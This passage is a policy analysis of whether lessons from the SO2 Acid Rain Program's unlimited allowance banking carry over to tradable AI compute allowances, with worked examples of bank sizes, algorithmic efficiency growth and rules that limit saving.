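The Acid Rain Program still requires plants to monitor their emissions and surrender allowances, and EPA reports that every plant complied in 2022. But the cap no longer restrains emissions. Plants are instead constrained by the state limits of the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule and the plant-by-plant standards for mercury and other toxic pollutants. In 2023, the state SO2 limits did not cover about 1,600 of the 3,236 units in the Acid Rain Program. If the government weakened these other rules, plants could emit far more SO2 than they do now without breaking the Acid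 Rain limit.

The surplus also makes it hard to revive the program with a lower cap. Suppose Congress set a new limit of 500,000 tons a year and accepted old allowances at one per ton. A bank of 56 million would cover 112 years of emissions at the new limit. To keep the bank from adding more than one extra year of emissions, Congress would have to require 112 old allowances per ton, which is nearly the same as canceling them.

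## What the case implies for AI compute allowances

Designers of tradable AI compute allowances have to decide whether holders may bank unused ones. The Acid Rain Program let companies bank all of theirs indefinitely. Whether the same rule would suit compute depends partly on what an allowance covers, and existing proposals differ widely on that.

Engineers measure AI computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Developers use this computing to build models (training) and to answer users with the finished models (inference).

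### Inference allowances and building permits

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes allowances for inference but not for training, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that a cap on training would damage research. Each allowance would let a company use a fixed amount of electrical power, such as one megawatt, for inference over a year. A government body would give allowances free to every company that computes more than a set amount, and would penalize any company that used more power than its allowances covered. Companies could sell spare allowances or save them for later years. Bornstein and Bedi want to reward efficient computing, which would reduce emissions from power plants and give small, efficient companies something to sell.

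They take their allocation formula from existing emissions programs:

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Under this formula, a company's allowances equal its output times a benchmark times an assistance factor. Output is the number of operations the company performs, and the benchmark is the power that an efficient company needs per operation. The regulator can use the assistance factor to favor or penalize particular companies. The total number of allowances has no fixed limit, because a company receives more when it computes more. Suppose the benchmark is one allowance per unit of computing, the assistance factor is 1, and a company needs only 0.8 allowances per unit. If it performs 100 units, it receives 100 allowances, uses 80 and saves 20. If it performs 200 units, it saves 40. By contrast, a company in the SO2 program that burned more coal in 1996 received no extra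 allowances.

Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies compute less under their system. In their model, each operation costs a, and allowances add a price b. A company's best number of operations falls from (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) to (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)), where k measures how strongly extra operations improve performance. With k = 1 and both costs at 0.01, the number falls from 10 to about 7.1, or 29 percent. The proof covers a single year and treats each company's allocation as fixed, so it leaves out saving allowances for later years and the extra allowances a company earns by computing more.

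In their Plan A, Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, aim to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe the part of the plan that resembles the SO2 program. Participating countries would cap their total production of robots and computing hardware. Governments would auction permits to build them, let companies trade the permits freely, and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. Growiec and colleagues mention no rule on saving permits.

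The Plan A cap rises every year. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes fourfold annual growth and a US cap for 2032 of 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. In a podcast summary, Rodriguez and Cox give the limit as one doubling a year. Over five years, the cap would grow 1,024-fold at the first rate and 32-fold at the second. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the permits might extend to consumer chips if their production seemed likely to roughly double.

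| | Bornstein and Bedi | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Power used for inference | Permission to build hardware |
| Cap | No fixed total | Rises two- or fourfold a year |
| Distribution | Free | Auction |
| Saving | Allowed | No rule in the summary by Growiec and colleagues |
| Aim | Efficiency, lower emissions, more competition | Slower progress toward superintelligence |

Other proposals limit computing without creating tradable allowances. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of its computing that a company can spend on making its models more capable at 15 percent. They estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast self-improvement by AI, by about a year. Under such a cap, a company has nothing to bank unless the rules let it carry its unused share forward.

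Governments have used FLOP counts mainly as thresholds. Bornstein and Bedi cite the European Union's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order, which used them to decide which models need closer monitoring. A threshold determines who must follow extra rules but does not ration computing, and a company that stays below it gains nothing it could sell or save.

The examples below use a simpler design than either proposal because it most closely matches the SO2 program. A regulator issues each developer a fixed number of allowances a year. Each allowance covers a set number of training operations, and developers may save allowances without limit.

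### What would have to carry over from SO2

The history of the SO2 bank supports unlimited saving of compute allowances only if all of these statements are also true of computing:

- Companies save allowances before a limit tightens.
- They spend their savings gradually.
- Moving use from one year to another does little harm.
- Spare allowances come from real restraint.
- The rules last long enough for savings to keep their value.

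### Saving before a limit tightens

Power companies saved SO2 allowances because they expected that cutting an additional ton of emissions would cost more after 2000. An AI developer that knew its allocation was about to shrink would have the same reason to save. It could postpone a training run, or find a way to train with fewer operations, and keep the unused allowances for later.

Growing demand could have the same effect without any change in the cap. The AI developer Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the analyst Josh You estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If demand for operations grows anywhere near that fast, a constant cap becomes tighter every year. The Hotelling rule then predicts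 heavy saving, because companies would buy allowances now to avoid much higher prices later.

A cap that rises fourfold a year would roughly keep pace with Anthropic's recent growth, so there would be much less reason to bank allowances, though demand might still grow faster than the cap. In the economic model behind AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s even with the limits, and the LessWrong review gives a price of about $200,000 per robot permit.

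However, waiting hurts a developer far more than it hurt a utility. A developer that postpones a model for a year may lose customers to a rival that does not, and may never catch up, whereas a utility that cut its emissions early in 1997 kept all its customers. In Ellerman and Montero's model, this means a higher discount rate, and raising the rate from 4 to 9 percent shrank the efficient SO2 bank by more than a third. If a developer thinks a model next year is worth half as much as the same model today, its discount rate is 100 percent, and it will save an allowance only if it expects the allowance's value to more than double.

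AI companies would probably save compute allowances before a tighter limit, but the SO2 record isn't enough to predict how much. The leading developers might save the least, while companies with no urgent use for their allowances would save more and could sell them to the leaders later.

### Spending the savings

In 2000, companies in the SO2 program could have drawn on their banked allowances to legally emit more than twice as much as that year's allowances permitted, but they used only a tenth of the bank. They had little to gain from rushing to use it. Emitting an extra ton saved a company some money on coal, but the company gained nothing by emitting it before others did. More than a hundred companies took part, and their fuel use grew by only a few percent a year.

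There are fewer AI developers than power companies in the Acid Rain Program, and the first developer to build a more capable model may gain a lasting advantage. Developers also have a technical reason to use their saved allowances all at once. Training with more operations generally produces a better model, so a developer that wants the best one will do a single large training run instead of adding a little to each of several.

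Trading could concentrate the saved allowances further. Suppose five developers have each saved allowances for 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and each receives 5 × 10²⁵ a year under a new, tighter cap. If one of them buys the other four's savings, it can use 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, which is 13 times its own new allocation, while the industry stays within its total. A purchase like this would have moved some SO2 pollution from one place to another, but with compute it would produce one model far ahead of anything the cap would allow a single company to train.

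A developer that tried to buy every spare allowance would drive up the price, but this would deter a rush only if the price exceeded the developer's expected gain. Rivals might also refuse to sell to one another, which would keep any single burst smaller but leave several companies with large banks of allowances.

Hardware is another limit, because a developer needs enough chips to use its banked allowances. But large developers already use many chips to serve customers, and could switch some of them to training for a few months. Bornstein and Bedi assume that OpenAI answers 2.5 billion prompts a day, at about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations each. That comes to about 7 × 10²⁶ operations a year, more than a developer would need to use up any of the banks described here.

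A regulator of AI compute would also have less time to react. The SO2 program could wait until the end of the year to check for shortfalls because it deducted a later allowance for each excess ton, which kept total emissions on track. A developer could finish a training run that exceeded its allowances before the yearly settlement, and it would still have the model after the regulator deducted later allowances.

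Frequent reporting would help. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a longer version of the compute reallocation proposal, suggests that companies disclose their compute use every two weeks and that outside auditors check the figures. Dean and Larsen think extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat, compared with about 3 percent for a typical SO2 monitor. Some of the necessary data already exists in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes figures on how the company divides its compute.

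### How much a year changes

In Burtraw and Mansur's model, a ton of SO2 did about the same harm no matter when a plant emitted it, so banking delayed harm without adding much to it.

Unlike a ton of sulfur dioxide, a computing operation has a growing effect over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, an operation saved for two years achieves as much as 6 × 6 = 36 operations today.

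The true rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the computing needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. But the effect of saving is large even at a low rate:

| Efficiency growth per year | Work done by one operation saved for one year | Two years | Three years |
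|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 6 times | 6 | 36 | 216 |
| 10 times | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

New allowances become more powerful at the same rate, so even without saving, a constant cap on operations becomes looser every year. To hold useful work constant at sixfold annual growth, a regulator would have to cut a cap of 10²⁶ operations to 1.7 × 10²⁵ in the second year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in the third. If a developer left 10 percent of its first-year allowances unused, those savings would then equal 60 percent of the second-year cap, or 3.6 times the third-year cap.

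How much this matters depends on the purpose of the limit. Bornstein and Bedi want to reduce emissions from power plants, and saving suits that aim about as well as it suited the SO2 program. A megawatt that a company saves this year and uses next year causes about the same emissions, or less if the electricity has become cleaner. If the company can answer more questions with that megawatt by then, that is a further benefit.

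Banking fits badly with limits meant to slow the development of dangerous capabilities, because the harm may depend on the size of the largest training run. Suppose some dangerous ability appears only in models trained with at least 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Without banking, a yearly limit of 10²⁶ operations per developer prevents anyone from training such a model within a year. With banking, a developer that uses half its allowances one year can train one the next.

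The strongest reply is that later use may also be safer, since researchers will have had more time to learn how to control AI systems. Whether it is safer depends on what they have learned by then. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, under which companies would cross each agreed limit only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. The owner of an ordinary saved allowance could use it whether or not safety research had caught up. A regulator could add a similar condition, but that would make allowances less valuable to save.

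### Spare allowances without restraint

Somewhere between 29 and 57 percent of the SO2 bank was windfall surplus, and compute allowances could easily produce a larger share. Consider a developer that receives 10²⁶ operations' worth of allowances a year for three years, and half as many from the fourth. It needs only 6 × 10²⁵ a year anyway (figures in units of 10²⁵ operations):

| Year | Allowances issued | Used | Bank at year's end |
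|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 5 | up to 17 | |

In the fourth year the developer can use 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, 3.4 times the new cap, even though it has never trained less than it wanted to. If it uses the bank slowly instead, the tighter cap has no effect for 12 years, because the bank can cover the 10²⁵ operations a year that the developer needs beyond its new allocation.

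Regulators could make such a mistake because developers usually keep their training figures secret. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Outsiders had generally assumed more. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commentator Vladimir Nesov said he had estimated 3 × 10²⁶ for one family of Claude models. If a regulator had issued allowances for 3 × 10²⁶ operations and the developer used 10²⁶, two-thirds of the allowances would have been spare from the start.

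These figures are for single models. A developer also runs experiments and trains other models, so its yearly total is higher. A regulator would need to know that total before setting a cap. EPA had a much easier task because it had public records of the fuel each plant burned, and it still issued too many allowances to units that joined voluntarily.

Better algorithms would add to the surplus. Suppose a developer wants each year's model to reflect three times as much useful work as the last, while efficiency grows sixfold a year. It then needs half as many operations each year. If it receives allowances for 10²⁶ operations a year and uses them all in the first, it will use 5 × 10²⁵ in the second and 2.5 × 10²⁵ in the third. Over the three years it would save allowances for 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations while its models improved as planned.

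Cheap western coal created a similar surplus in the SO2 program, but utilities that burned cleaner coal for their own reasons still emitted less SO2. A developer whose algorithms improve needs fewer operations, but the model it trains is just as capable as before. If the limit exists to slow the growth of capabilities, the resulting surplus is not progress toward that goal.

Kaplan attributes much of the recent improvement in Claude to algorithms. Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then improve it through reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and learns from the results. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's figures for three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, which had nearly identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A developer whose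 allowances covered only pretraining could have saved many of them while its models kept getting better.

Companies could also create a surplus by relabeling their work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which uses of computing a limit should cover. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress, because companies will adjust their activities to avoid the limit. Banking makes relabeling a bigger problem, since a developer that disguised a training project as product development could save the allowances it avoided using.

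An auction reduces the problem but does not remove it. A developer that must pay for allowances has no reason to buy 10²⁶ if it needs 6 × 10²⁵, unless it expects the price to rise. But if the regulator offers more allowances than developers need in total, the auction price falls toward zero and a large reserve costs almost nothing.

Some banked compute allowances would come from real restraint. Faisal reports that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks in late 2026 because of concerns about AI improving itself. Under a cap of 10²⁶ operations a year, a six-week pause would free about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations' worth of allowances. The company could then add them to the postponed run and train a larger model than it had planned. Cutting SO2 early and emitting it later still gave lakes some years to recover, but the benefit of a pause in AI development depends entirely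 on what people do with the time.

### Rules that change

SO2 allowances lost nearly all their value after EPA and the courts changed the rules. Compute rules would probably have to change more often, because every improvement in algorithms changes what a given number of operations can do.

Anthropic has already changed the compute threshold it recommends for regulation. When it supported SB 53, a California law on AI safety, it described 10²⁶ operations as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss some capable models.

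Suppose a regulator follows that advice and lowers the yearly cap in the earlier example from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations after the third year. The developer's bank of 1.2 × 10²⁶ would then equal 12 years of new allowances. If the regulator honors the bank, the lower cap would do little to limit the developer for years. Canceling the bank would break a promise and make companies less willing to save allowances again.

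A rush to use allowances before a cancellation would also be more likely with compute than it was with SO2. Power plants with scrubbers had little use for their old SO2 allowances when those became worthless, but an AI developer that expected to lose its saved allowances at the end of the year could use them all in a training run.

Plan A has another source of instability, because it depends on several governments keeping an agreement. Rodriguez and Cox report that the pause could last indefinitely if researchers have not worked out how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A company that saved a permit would not know whether it could use it in five years, or ever. But a commenter on backslashN's post argued that if frontier models need less computing than Plan A assumes, secret projects are easier to run and the pause cannot last as long.

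Lawmakers could prepare for some of this by writing the power to discount saved allowances into the original law. EPA's surrender ratios failed in court partly because Congress had defined an allowance as permission to emit one ton. But a company has less reason to save allowances if it knows the regulator may discount them at any time. A compute regulator would need the freedom to react quickly to new evidence, while unlimited saving works best when the rules stay the same for decades.

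### Reasons to allow some saving

If allowances expire every December, a developer loses any it hasn't used by then. A utility with spare allowances could save some money by burning dirtier coal. A developer can nearly always find an extra experiment to run, and needs only enough chips and electricity to run it. The developer in the example would have 4 × 10²⁵ operations to use up each year. If it used them all, it would perform 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations over the four years, the same number as if it had saved them and used the whole bank in the fourth.

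So unlimited saving moves 1.2 × 10²⁶ of those operations into one year, when each accomplishes more, even though it does not always add to total computing. If the developer would have left its spare allowances unused, a ban on saving would hold its total to 2.3 × 10²⁶. A regulator would have to judge how many developers have a limited need for computing.

Saving allowances also lowers costs, though the SO2 evidence suggests the gain is modest. In Toyama's simulations, a ban on carrying allowances from Phase I into Phase II raised companies' costs by only about a third of one percent. Most of the possible cost reduction came from having the companies that could cut emissions at the lowest cost make the cuts, and trading can achieve that without banking. Trading may work less well among AI developers if they are reluctant to sell to rivals.

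A small reserve would also have practical uses. A training run that starts in November and ends in February needs allowances from two calendar years. A developer may have to repeat part of a run after a hardware failure, or retrain a model to fix a safety problem. Companies in the SO2 program used a small part of their bank in a similar way in 2003, when natural gas prices jumped.

Banking might also lead developers with many saved allowances to support a lower compute cap that they would otherwise oppose. When a cap tightens, scarcity raises the price of allowances, as it did for SO2 before CAIR, so companies with savings gain as long as their old allowances still count. But each saved allowance would weaken the new cap, and power companies with SO2 allowances went to court when EPA reduced the value of later ones.

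### Limits on the bank

Between unlimited saving and none, a regulator has several options. The earlier example gives a rough test of each one, if the developer uses its oldest allowances first, as EPA assumes by default:

| Rule | Most the developer can use in year 4 (operations) | Multiple of the new cap |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited saving | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.4 |
| Allowances expire after one extra year | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.0 |
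| Saved allowances lose five-sixths of their value each year | 5.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 |
| Savings can add at most 10 percent to the year's cap | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 |
| No saving | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 |

An expiry date does little to limit banking. The developer covers all of its third-year needs with second-year allowances, so it carries all of its third-year allowances, which cover 10²⁶ operations, into the fourth year.

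If a saved allowance loses five-sixths of its compute each year while efficiency grows sixfold, it always covers about the same amount of work as when the regulator issued it. If efficiency instead grew tenfold a year, saving would again increase the total work, though much more slowly than without a discount. A fixed yearly discount rate avoids the unpredictability that was one reason EPA rejected flow control for SO2, but the regulator has to choose the rate from uncertain estimates of algorithmic progress.

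The discount also removes most of the incentive to cut compute use early. A developer would save an allowance only if it expected the price to rise more than sixfold in a year, so it would keep just a few for emergencies and for runs that cross the end of the year. The 10 percent limit allows the same uses without requiring an estimate of algorithmic progress, and it also caps how far any developer can exceed a year's limit with its own savings. A program with the 10 percent limit would still need a rule against buying other developers' allowances for one very large run.
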